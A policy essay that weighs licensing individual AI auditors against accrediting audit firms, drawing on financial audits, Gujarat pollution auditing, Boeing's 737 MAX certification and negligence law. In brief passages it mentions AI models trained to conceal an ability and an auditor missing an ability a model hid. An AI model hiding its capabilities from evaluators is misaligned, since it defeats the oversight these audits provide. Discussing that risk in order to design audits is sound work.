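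The contrast between courses and degrees weakens the case for a licence based on academic credentials. The company's courses taught practical skills, such as how to spot a faked payroll. The equivalent for an AI assessor might be practice on models that researchers have trained to conceal an ability. A licensing board or an accreditor could require such training, but in this case the firm provided it without a requirement from either.

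The study can't show whether individual auditors matter more than firms, because all of its auditors worked for the same firm. A longer list of violations also isn't always more accurate, since an auditor can be too strict. But the differences arose under one company's procedures, so even if an accreditor had approved those procedures, customers would still have received noticeably different audits depending on the auditor. Customers seem to give this little thought. Managers told Short and colleagues that they chose auditing firms carefully and then mostly let the firms pick the individual auditors.

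Who pays the auditor has a larger effect (8%) than whether the auditor is returning. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the effect of payment more directly.

### Signing the report

A licence limits who can sign a report and attaches the signer's name and reputation to it. Several countries have added the signer's name to reports without changing the entry requirements, so studies of those changes can isolate the effect of naming.

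Since 2009, British audit partners have had to sign reports in their own names as well as their firms'. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British audits before and after the change, using companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe as controls. Audit quality and fees both rose. *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality* lists the improvements as smaller abnormal accruals, fewer companies narrowly meeting an earnings target, more audit reports with reservations, and earnings figures that were more informative to investors. Liu (2017), in *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information*, found that British financial analysts also had better information afterwards, partly because audits had improved.

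The American rule of 2017 was weaker. Partners still sign only the firm's name, and the firm files the partner's name with the PCAOB on a separate form, up to 35 days after the report first appears in a filing. *Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) found that audit quality and fees rose in the rule's first year. But it only compared audits before and after the rule, so anything else that changed that year could have caused the rise.

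Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, tried to rule this out. Li had also co-written the British study. They used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change among the companies affected by a rule:

effect = (after − before, affected companies) − (after − before, comparison companies)

One comparison group consisted of companies that already named their audit partners in published material from shareholder meetings. The other consisted of companies whose audit reports were signed shortly before the rule began. Like Burke and colleagues, the researchers saw signs of improvement when they simply compared results before and after the rule. After subtracting the changes in the comparison groups, they found no significant effect on eight of nine measures of quality, but companies did recognise bad news in their earnings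 sooner. Fees rose by about 4% relative to the companies that already named partners, but not significantly relative to the other group.

Naming may still have helped. For the eight measures without a significant effect, the data don't rule out an effect of up to a third of a standard deviation, which would be worth having. The study also covered only the first year.

The difference between Britain and America could have several causes. Partners may feel more responsible when they sign a report than when they are named on a form that few people read. American partners already faced PCAOB inspections and a greater risk of lawsuits, so naming them may have added little pressure. The British rule also came in during the financial crisis, when other things were changing how auditors behaved, although Carcello and Li's comparison companies should have removed some of that effect.

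Signing can't be the whole explanation, because the Netherlands also introduced personal signatures, and a 2014 study by Blay, Notbohm and colleagues detected no substantial change in quality there. They used Britain before its own rule as a comparison, and their statistical tests suggested that they would probably have noticed an effect large enough to matter economically.

Audit partners' names may become more useful as people learn how to use them. *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (Aobdia, Castellani and Richardson, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) reports that when one of an American partner's clients restated its accounts, the share prices of the partner's other clients fell by 0.86 percentage points more than those of other companies affected by the news. Investors had evidently connected the companies through the partner's name, though this shows how they judged the partner, not whether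 audits improved. Aobdia advises the PCAOB, which introduced the rule requiring partners to be named.

In Illinois the lead auditor will sign the report itself, which is closer to the British rule, and American AI auditors face no inspections like the PCAOB's. Both facts suggest that a signature could do more for AI audits than it did for American financial audits. But investors learn about bad financial audits through restatements, which came on average a little over two years after the start of the period with the errors, according to Cunningham and colleagues. AI audits have no equivalent of restatements, so a lead auditor could sign several poor reports and still have a clean public record.

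Naming individual auditors can also change which clients they take. Deng, Kim and Ye (2019), in *Audit Partner Identification, Assignment, and the Labor Market for Audit Talent*, built a model in which naming partners distorts how they are matched to clients. In AI, an assessor with a good reputation might avoid the most reckless developer, leaving the hardest audit to someone with less reputation to lose.

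### Whether licensing raises quality

The partners in the signature studies were qualified both before and after the rules changed, so those studies can't show the effect of an entry requirement. Research on licensing in other occupations can show it, but the results conflict.

Some of the strongest evidence for licensing individuals comes from American midwives. Between 1900 and 1940, states and cities began to require midwives to hold a licence, at different times and with different rules. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, used those differences to estimate that licensing reduced deaths among mothers by about 7%. Many midwives had little formal training, and better hygiene could have prevented some of the deaths, so a basic requirement could remove dangerous ignorance. Researchers could also see the result in death records.

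*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) found much less benefit from licensing. It studied a large American website where people hire plumbers, electricians and other tradespeople. Customers paid far more attention to prices and reviews than to whether the site had verified a licence. States and trades with stricter licensing rules had less competition and higher prices, but customers were no more satisfied. Satisfaction is a poor measure of safety, since a homeowner can give five stars to an electrician whose wiring causes a fire years later. A developer could likewise be satisfied with an AI auditor who missed a problem.

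Studies are split on whether licensing raises teacher quality. *Does Teacher Testing Raise Teacher Quality?* (Angrist and Guryan, 2008) found that compulsory tests were associated with higher pay but no improvement in teachers' educational backgrounds. Larsen, Ju and colleagues (2020) found that stricter requirements, especially for academic coursework, raised the bottom of the quality range for secondary teachers, as a minimum standard is meant to. But they measured quality by the selectivity of the colleges teachers attended, not by what pupils learned. Kane, Rockoff and Staiger (2008) used pupils' test results in New York City and found that teachers' effectiveness varied far more within each certification group than the averages differed between groups.

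The most relevant case may be accounting. American states gradually began to require 150 hours of university credit for an accountant's licence, in effect a fifth year of study. *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios, 2022) found that fewer people entered the profession, including fewer strong candidates. Those who qualified under the new rule did no better in their careers than those who hadn't needed the extra year. Several states have since opened routes to a licence that don't require it.

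Licensing often shrinks an occupation. Blair and Chung (2019) compared neighbouring areas across state borders and estimated that licensing reduced the number of workers by 17% to 27% on average. Losing a fifth of the people who can lead a frontier assessment would do more harm if they were the ones with good offers from developers.

Midwife licensing probably worked because the required minimum was easy to learn and many people fell below it. The Illinois law sets almost no minimum for a lead auditor, so a modest test of statistics and evidence could exclude some clearly unsuitable people. The accounting results suggest that requiring another year of university would be much harder to justify.

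### Agreement between AI assessors

No study yet compares professional AI auditors within and between firms. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing whole AI systems, helps explain why. More than 66% of the audits it covers are concepts or proposals, and most lack an external, independent auditor.

Some smaller studies do measure agreement between assessors. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score 60% of the time and were within one point 97% of the time. They tended to disagree when a control was described in writing but they had no separate evidence to inspect. That is worrying for Illinois, where much of an auditor's evidence could be documents describing what the developer did.

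Experts can also disagree about more basic questions. For *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026), five experts classified two systems under the EU's AI Act. All five called a hiring tool high-risk. For the other system, three chose high-risk, one thought the Act prohibited it, and one couldn't tell. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four people sorted 87 of the Act's requirements into three types. Their agreement was fairly good overall (kappa 0.69), but lowest for the type that took the most judgement about AI.

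Assessors can disagree about frontier safety reports too. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), pairs of analysts checked developers' chemical and biological tests against a detailed list of criteria. They still found subjective judgement unavoidable and had to settle a few disagreements by majority vote.

Other studies suggest that the method can matter more than who applies it. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) covers 2,160 attempts by AI agents at tasks for businesses such as airlines and shops. The benchmark's own scoring and an AI judge gave the same verdict on only 56% of them, yet the AI judge repeated its own verdict 98% of the time when it judged the same attempt twice. A firm that checked its results by repeating its usual method would therefore have found almost nothing wrong.

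AI auditors that question other models also vary in their findings. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) had several models audit others and found that the results depended heavily on which model audited which. Auditors running on GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5 gave very different estimates of how often one DeepSeek model complied with harmful requests.

The standard that reviewers apply can matter just as much. *One note in three* (2026) illustrates this with AI tools that write up doctors' appointments. Missing information made up between 54% and 86% of the errors in published audits, and 23% in the paper's own review. The tools differ, but the paper shows that changing the reviewers' instructions could produce a gap as wide as the one between the published audits.

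If methods explain most of the disagreement, accreditation has an advantage, because a firm usually chooses the method and an accreditor can inspect it. But somebody still has to notice when the method doesn't suit a new model, and the factory audits suggest that people following the same procedures will differ in what they notice.

A fairly simple experiment could separate the firm's effect from that of its people. Six firms could each put two teams on the same model, with the same access and no contact between the teams. The firm would matter most if teams from the same firm agreed much more often than teams from different firms, and the people would matter most if they agreed no more often. The researchers would also need to plant some faults in the model, since all 12 teams could agree and be wrong. If each team used as much computing power as METR did in its Hugging Face investigation,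 the computing credits alone would be worth about $4.8 million.

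## Which model better protects independence

A competent assessor can still write a misleading report if an honest one would hurt the firm's business or the assessor's career. A client that dislikes the findings can hire a different firm next year, and a firm that fears losing the client can deny the assessor a promotion. An assessor who hopes to work for the developer one day also has a reason not to annoy its managers. A licence helps most against pressure from the employer, and accreditation can reduce pressure from clients, but under either model the developer still pays for its own audit.

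### Clients, employers and future jobs

The pressure a client puts on a firm depends on how much business the firm could lose by being critical:

pressure = *Δq* × *V*

Here *V* is what the business is worth to the firm, and *Δq* is how much a critical report raises the chance of losing it. Suppose a developer's account should bring in $1 million of profit a year for another five years, which is worth about $4.3 million today at a 5% discount rate. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the account by 30 percentage points, it costs the firm about $1.3 million on average. Illinois forbids fees that depend on an audit's result, but this pressure comes from future fees, which the ban doesn't cover.

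Evidence from credit ratings suggests that the size of *V* matters. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

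An accreditor can reduce *V* by forbidding a firm to sell consultancy to the companies it audits, or by limiting how much of its income can come from one client. It can also require someone outside the audit team to approve the conclusion. A licence gives the assessor a reason to refuse to sign, but the firm still stands to lose the client and may look for a more agreeable licence holder.

Licensing protects independence better when the pressure comes from the employer, because a licence protects an assessor who refuses to sign. An accreditor can ask how the firm sets bonuses and why it took someone off an audit. But it mostly sees the firm's written records, and few managers record that they removed an assessor for being difficult.

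Neither licensing nor accreditation does much to stop assessors from favouring a developer they hope to work for later. The accreditor supervises the firm, which has no part in the job offer. A licensing board does supervise the assessor, but the assessor may not need the licence after joining the developer.

| Source of pressure | What a licence does | What accreditation does | A more direct remedy |
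|---|---|---|---|
| The client could drop the firm | Little, because the firm still loses the client | Some, through limits on consultancy and on relying on one client | Someone else chooses and pays the firm |
| The employer could punish the assessor | A good deal, if the work requires a licence and other firms are hiring | Some, through checks on pay and staffing | A ban on interference and a direct line to the regulator |
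| The client could hire the assessor later | Almost nothing, unless it comes with a waiting period | Almost nothing, unless the firm would lose the client | A cooling-off period |

The auditee-pays model has advantages. Taxpayers don't pay for the audits, a developer may be more open with an assessor it chose, and a firm with a valuable reputation has a reason to protect it. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation may do more to keep auditors honest in markets with only a few large audit firms, but they add that recent American history suggests it isn't enough without a regulator. In every audit market they knew of in 2013, the audited company hired the auditor directly.

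Max Bazerman and others are more pessimistic, arguing that auditors deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If so, changing auditors' incentives might achieve little. Duflo and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Auditing pollution in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution have had to hire a private firm to audit them every year. The auditors visit three times, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and send a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

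On paper, the system already had much of what supporters of licensing and accreditation want:

- Each audit team had four members with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology.
- At least two of them needed a year's experience in environmental management.
- The regulator recertified each team every two years.
- A team could audit at most 15 factories a year.
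- A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row.
- The regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

But the factory chose and paid the firm, and hardly anyone checked the results. Factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly $800 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

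The researchers worked with the regulator on an experiment covering 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They chose about half at random and changed four things for them in 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
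3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These were called back-checks.
4. In the second year, the fund paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent the same engineers to some of those factories, without warning the auditors, to compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

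Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, while the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors put 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. A reading just under the limit makes a factory appear to comply without looking suspiciously clean.

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported too many factories as just under the limit for particles.

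Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limits barely rose. Duflo and colleagues link this to enforcement, because the regulator rarely closed factories that were slightly over a limit but often acted harshly against those at more than ten times the limit. The average fall also depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

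### The same auditors under two sets of rules

The experiment changed the auditors' incentives but not their credentials. The researchers recruited from firms the regulator had already certified, and some firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the difference in results, because the same firm's reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit under the new system.

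Many of the firms that had been inventing readings could measure pollution accurately when they had a reason to, which also counts against the claim that auditors can't be impartial.

Supporters of licensing could reply that Gujarat had certificates but no discipline. This is a fair objection, because a threat to decertify auditors means little if nobody checks their readings. Back-checks raised the chance of getting caught, which was also the most important number in the licence-as-bond calculation. They may have worked partly by making auditors fear losing their certificates, in which case certification helped.

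The researchers introduced the changes together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Auditors reported about 0.26 standard deviations more pollution when accuracy pay began, which is some evidence that it helped, but the researchers didn't assign the bonus at random. They also expected the changes to depend on one another. Without checks, auditors could take the higher pay and report no more accurately. Back-checks without random assignment would leave firms with a reason to build a reputation for leniency.

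The whole package cost about $1,300 per factory, and Duflo and colleagues very tentatively put the benefits at $7,300. It ran for only two years, and the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors if it had run longer.

### Assigning auditors to AI developers

A state could copy much of this for frontier AI. It could charge each large developer a fee, put the money in a fund and draw the auditor from a list. This would bring *Δq* close to zero, because a developer couldn't drop a firm for being critical or reward it for being lenient.

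Random assignment makes credentials more important, because someone would have to decide which auditors are eligible. A state that forces an incompetent auditor on a developer will probably end up in court, since the developer is not responsible for the choice as it would be if it had hired the auditor itself. Accrediting firms suits this task better than licensing only the lead assessor, because the state would be assigning a whole team with secure facilities.

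Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, while frontier AI may have only a few suitable ones. If six firms qualify and a developer has recently paid four of them for other work, only two remain for random assignment. A new auditor also needs time to learn how a developer works. Where this is difficult, as in financial auditing, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year.

Back-checks should also work differently. If the state re-examined a random 20% of audits and each firm did one a year, a firm would go five years between checks on average. It would be better to repeat 20% of the individual tests within every audit, which is closer to what the engineers did in Gujarat. The chance of selecting at least one of *k* bad tests is then

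1 − 0.8^*k*

| Bad tests in the audit | Chance that a back-check covers at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |

Repeating tests chosen at random would catch an auditor who cut corners throughout, but would probably miss one who fudged only the most important test. The state should therefore always repeat the most important tests and choose the others at random. The engineers in Gujarat could take a new sample from the same chimney, but an AI developer may have changed its model by the time a second team arrives, so it would need to keep the version the auditor tested.

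Central payment wouldn't make assessors fully independent, because they would still need the developer's cooperation. METR, for example, relied on free credits from OpenAI. A developer that can't dismiss an auditor could still answer questions slowly or provide less computing power than the tests need. The state could include the computing costs in the fee and set deadlines for access.

Even accurate reports may not change what developers do. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, but the maximum penalty for a first violation in Illinois is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the audit duty covers.

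Illinois could ask developers to report what they paid for an audit and how many hours of testing it included. This would provide part of the benefit without the state choosing the auditor. Low audit prices in Gujarat were a sign that auditors weren't doing the work, and a frontier audit that costs less than the computing power it needs should raise similar suspicion.

### Rotation and cooling-off periods

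Rotation limits how long an auditor can work for the same client. American rules require the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step aside after five years and stay off it for another five, but the same firm can stay indefinitely. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the American stock market, supported compulsory rotation of firms in 2002, but Congress didn't adopt it. The European Union generally requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, although member states can allow longer.

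Changing only the lead partner brings in someone with fewer personal ties to the client, but the firm still has as much to lose. Changing the firm reduces *V*. In the earlier example, a critical report cost the firm $1.3 million on average when it expected five more years of work. That cost would fall to about $560,000 with two years left and to zero in the final year.

Gujarat's three-year limit shows why rotation may not be enough. Firms still gained from being lenient, because other factories wanted lenient auditors. *V* therefore includes both the firm's current account and the work it could win from other clients. A frontier audit firm that had to leave one developer would seek work from the few others, all of which could find out how strict it had been.

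Rotation also means losing some expertise. Short and colleagues' study of factory audits suggests that new auditors help, but a factory is easier to understand than a frontier developer. A compromise would be to keep the same firm for several years and regularly bring in a second team to repeat some of its work.

A cooling-off period makes someone wait before moving between an auditor and a client. Under American law, a firm can't audit a listed company if the company's chief executive or chief financial officer worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous year. The rule puts the burden on the company and the firm, which will want to avoid a disrupted audit, so it would still work against an assessor who no longer cared about losing a licence.

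The main weakness is that it covers only a few senior jobs. A frontier assessor is more likely to become a safety researcher at a developer than its chief financial officer, so an AI version would have to cover technical jobs too.

A short wait before assessors can join a developer may also do little. Suppose a developer would pay an assessor $200,000 a year more than they earn now for the last ten years of their career. A one-year wait removes a tenth of that gain, and a two-year wait removes a fifth. A five-year wait would remove half, but it would also discourage many good people from becoming assessors. In a field this small, a wait of one or two years for people who led an audit, and none for junior testers, seems about right.

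The two-year gap in certifiers' rules applies to moves in the other direction, from advising a client to auditing it. Illinois sets no waiting period for either kind of move, but a lead auditor negotiating a job with the developer should certainly have to disclose it as a conflict of interest.

### Company engineers who sign for the government

American aircraft certification is fairly close to a natural experiment on who should choose the assessor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new aircraft designs but relies on people outside the agency for much of the work, and it has changed how it selects them.

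The federal government has used private individuals to examine aircraft since at least 1927 (FAA, 2005). In the 1940s it began appointing "designees", including engineers who could approve parts of a design on its behalf. A designee held a personal appointment, somewhat like a licence, although the FAA could withdraw it at any time and for any reason. Some designees were independent consultants, but many others worked for the manufacturers whose products they approved.

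The government started delegating work to whole organisations in the 1950s. In 2005 the FAA merged several such schemes into one programme, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), and opened it to more companies. Under ODA, the FAA authorises a company, which sets up a unit of employees to do the government's work. The company picks the unit's members, who are "not considered appointed by the FAA".

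The FAA planned to review companies' choices at first and step back once a company had shown that it could choose well. Boeing, Piper Aircraft and a large aerospace trade group objected even to that, because they thought reviewing individuals contradicted the idea of supervising a system. Their argument closely resembles the case for accrediting AI assessment firms. The FAA largely agreed with the principle, saying that managing organisations was more efficient than managing their employees and that organisations' approvals were as good as its own.

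Of the 36 people and groups that commented on the FAA's proposal, 14 opposed it, including two unions with members at the agency. One commenter warned that the FAA would do less technical checking and that safety would eventually suffer. The FAA replied that its staff could concentrate on the most critical matters.

The agency also expected many individual designees at large companies to give up their personal appointments and join the new units. They would keep doing similar work for the same employer, but the company would now select them.

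### Pressure at Boeing

Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX in 2012. Its larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down. On the two aircraft that crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, MCAS relied on a single sensor, and false readings from it made the software force the nose down repeatedly.

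*Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) describes a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who worked for the FAA. Boeing carried it out after the FAA found evidence of undue pressure. Almost 40% of those who replied said they had experienced such pressure, and 25% had felt it from outside their direct line of management. They also complained of heavy workloads and uncertainty about their dual roles.

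Yet the unit completed seven internal audits in 2018 and 2019 and found no violations of the rules on undue pressure. Conditions may have improved after the survey. But one of the audits noted that staff lacked confidence in the process for reporting pressure, and in November 2018 the FAA began formal action against Boeing over five alleged cases of interference, pressure or conflicting duties. An accreditor that read only the company's procedures and internal audits could have concluded that the unit was well protected from pressure.

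The FAA sent Boeing two more letters about possible undue pressure, in June 2019 and March 2020, according to Claims Journal's *Lawmakers Probing Boeing 737 Max Seek Safety Agency's Employee Survey Records* (2020). Boeing later agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases. Both included allegations of pressure or interference, and one concerned the structure of the unit, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

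Dual roles can cause problems even when no manager makes a threat. A Senate Commerce Committee document describes an engineer who had to test General Electric engines for the FAA while preparing them to pass those tests. He said this "would cross a line that should not be crossed".

In February 2021 the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that Boeing's arrangements did not make the unit's staff independent enough. It also found that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

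### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress responded in December 2020 by giving the FAA back the final say over individuals. Since January 1, 2022, a company that designs aircraft or engines has needed the agency's approval for each new unit member. PolicyRisk's *Approval of Organization Designation Authorization Unit Members* reproduces the law, 49 U.S.C. 44741. The FAA has 30 days to decide and may not delegate the decision to a company. It must consider the candidate's technical skill, knowledge of the rules, enforcement record and moral character.

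The FAA can withdraw its approval of a member at any time, and the member can appeal within the agency but not to a court. Congress also ordered a review of members already serving in the units of companies that make large passenger aircraft, so that they couldn't avoid the new standard altogether.

The result combines elements of both models. The company holds the authorisation and nominates its people, and the regulator approves each of them. But Congress didn't change who pays them, and they are still employees, contractors or consultants of the company, or work for one of its suppliers.

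A companion law, 49 U.S.C. 44742, makes it illegal for a supervisor at a maker of large aircraft to interfere with a unit member's work. According to the text in FindLaw, interference includes harassment, threats, and assigning duties outside the unit that conflict with the member's work for the FAA. The ban on conflicting duties covers problems like the General Electric engineer's. A supervisor who breaks the law can be fined.

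The reporting route is weaker because a unit member must report interference to a company office, which investigates before sending the report and its findings to the FAA. An employee who already distrusts the company may be reluctant to report there.

Elias explains that the FAA must also assign its own safety advisers to the units at large aircraft and engine makers, and that neither the company nor the agency may stop them from talking to unit members. Congress also tried to reduce pressure on the FAA's own staff by barring the agency from giving them bonuses for meeting certification deadlines. Staff can't supervise the oversight of a company they worked for in the previous year, and former inspectors and certification engineers face limits on dealing with the agency on behalf of companies they oversaw.

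### After the reform

The FAA surveyed Boeing's unit members between May and July 2021, after Congress had banned interference but before individual approval began. *Boeing employees' safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* (Levin) reports that 35% raised concerns about conflicts of interest or a lack of independence. It isn't clear how many people the FAA questioned or how it chose them, so the figure doesn't show an improvement on the 40% from 2016. In a letter to Boeing quoted by Stars and Stripes (2021), the FAA warned that the company still strongly influenced "how unit members are appointed, managed, and allowed to perform authorized functions".

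In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress released its report. The Air Current reports that the panel credited Boeing for reorganising how it managed unit members. The panel's text, reproduced in the forum thread *Boeing at X-Roads*, states that the change had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. But retaliation was still possible through salaries and through furlough rankings, which affect whom a company temporarily lays off. AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight* adds that unit members feared retaliation for speaking up.

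In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The agency alleged that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The member had already decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards. The FAA had begun approving new members individually at least 20 months before the alleged incident, so approval evidently didn't prevent such pressure.

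Later that month the FAA let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some newly built 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA had taken over this work in 2019 for the 737 MAX and in 2022 for the 787. Boeing and FAA inspectors would issue the certificates in alternate weeks, which gives the FAA a regular sample of its own decisions to compare with Boeing's.

Congress has kept the reform. In 2024 it extended funding for individual approvals to 2028, along with regular briefings on which people the FAA rejects and why. PolicyRisk's *Interference with the Duties of Organization Designation Authorization Unit Members* shows that the ban on interference was still in force in April 2026.

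### Would individual appointment have prevented the crashes?

Individual appointment alone would probably not have prevented the crashes, even though they followed the decision to let companies choose their own unit members. The FAA loosened its control of individuals in 2005, approved a dangerous aircraft in 2017 and tightened its control again in 2022.

Designees with personal appointments were often company employees too. They depended on the manufacturer for their salaries and promotions, so much of the pressure remained even though the FAA had appointed them. Even with such an appointment, a Boeing engineer in 2016 could have faced the same manager and deadline.

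The FAA also lacked important information. Boeing changed the design of MCAS in March 2016, and that September the FAA delegated certification of the flight computer, including the MCAS logic, to Boeing. According to Elias, the agency did not receive full details of how MCAS worked until January 2019, after the first crash. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about the software. At a company that size, even an honest designee approving one component may not know, and so cannot report, how another team has changed the system.

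The FAA's limited capacity was another problem. Elias reports that the FAA office that mainly oversaw Boeing had about 40 staff in 2021, while AVweb counts about 1,000 members in Boeing's unit in 2024. The inspector general found that the FAA's engineers struggled to balance certifying aircraft with overseeing the unit. Experience was also scarce. FLYING's *FAA Critical of Boeing Safety Culture* reports that both Boeing and the FAA lost engineers around the time of the pandemic. Having to choose every unit member would have added to the FAA's workload.

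Some of the mistakes had little to do with independence. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a fault in MCAS faster than they did, and an independent engineer could have accepted the same assumption. The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, which didn't deal properly with new technology in old designs.

Official inquiries disagreed about how much to blame delegation. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff, blamed a combination of engineers' faulty assumptions, managers' lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". An expert committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation thought delegation was still appropriate and effective, but wanted units to be completely independent when they acted for the FAA.

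The best argument for individual appointment is that it gives the assessor direct contact with the regulator. Under the older system, a designee normally dealt directly with an FAA engineer, while a unit member answered to managers at Boeing. Direct contact might have helped someone raise a concern about MCAS before the software reached customers. But the law can require that contact without having the regulator choose the person, as Congress did when it required safety advisers.

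Personal accountability also depends on whether the regulator enforces it. After Boeing delivered 737 MAX aircraft with a cockpit warning that didn't work as intended, the FAA took no action against the unit members because they had followed their approved process. Two House Democrats, DeFazio and Larsen, complained about the FAA's response in a letter to the inspector general.

The reform doesn't show which model better protects independence either, because several things changed at once. Since 2020 the FAA has begun approving individuals, Congress has banned interference and required advisers, and Boeing has reorganised its unit. If pressure has fallen, nobody can tell which change was responsible. The agency still has other weaknesses. DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that those processes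 were not effective, although it examined how Boeing builds aircraft, not how it gets designs approved.

The aircraft case is most relevant in AI to a developer's own safety testers, who work for the company they assess. If a state ever relied on their signatures, approving them individually would not be enough. They would also need protected time for the state's work, pay that the product's managers don't control, and an official they could speak to without the company's permission.

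Outside auditors need some of the same protection. Illinois officials will get only a redacted copy of the audit report. An auditor could therefore know about a danger that the state can't see, much as people at Boeing understood MCAS better than the FAA did. Illinois could fix this by letting the lead auditor send the full report directly to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency, which would then need someone who could understand it.

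## Who is liable when an assessment is wrong

An auditor who misses a danger in Illinois will not owe the state a penalty, because the Act's penalties apply to developers. Other AI laws are also lenient towards assessors. California can remove an auditor from its register, and New York City fines employers that use unaudited hiring tools. The EU's AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance, but Langenbucher (2026) points out in *AI Gatekeepers* that the Act gives nobody a right to sue for damages. It also doesn't make clear whose claims the insurance should cover, though Langenbucher thinks it is more likely to mean the developer's than the public's.

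No AI law yet appears to give injured people a claim against an assessor, so they would have to rely on general law, mainly negligence.

### The steps of a negligence claim

Suppose an assessor reports that a model can't break into well-defended computer networks. The developer releases the model, criminals use it to shut down a hospital's systems, and several patients die. To win damages from the assessor, the hospital or the patients' families would have to establish five things:

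1. Duty: the assessor had to take care to protect them, and not only the developer that paid for the report.
2. Standard of care: what a competent assessor would have done.
3. Breach: this assessor did less than that.
4. Causation: careful work would have prevented the harm.
5. Loss: they suffered a kind of harm for which the law awards compensation.

A wrong conclusion doesn't prove a breach, since even a thorough assessor could miss an ability that the model hid. The claimants would probably need an expert to explain what the assessment lacked, such as more attempts at each task or better hacking tools for the model.

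Causation could be even harder to prove. Claimants must normally show that a careful assessment would more likely than not have prevented the harm. Suppose there was an 80% chance that a careful test would have revealed the ability, a 70% chance that the developer would then have fixed the model or held it back, and an 80% chance that the criminals would have failed without it. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 45%. The claim could therefore fail even though each step is likely on its own, although a jury that considered the steps one at a time might accept it. The yearly Illinois audit adds another difficulty, because a model could do harm before the auditor arrives.

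### What a licence changes

In an ordinary negligence case, a jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care. Jurors can hear what others in the trade do and still find the whole trade careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although few of their competitors carried them.

Courts treat doctors and lawyers differently from most other defendants. *Software as a Profession* (Choi, 2020) explains that in their cases the jury decides what the profession's custom is and whether the defendant followed it, but normally can't reject the custom as unreasonable. If competent practitioners disagree, a defendant can follow either school of thought. This standard can be stricter or more lenient than a jury's own view of reasonable care.

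American courts have mostly refused to treat software developers as professionals in this sense. In 1992 a federal court found that computer consultants did not qualify under New York law, partly because they had no state licence or higher code of ethics. A Wisconsin appeals court reached a similar result in 2009 after considering eight characteristics of a profession. Kaner (1996) wrote in *Computer Malpractice* that malpractice law recognised neither software development nor software testing as a profession, and put the number of successful computer malpractice suits in the United States at between one and five.

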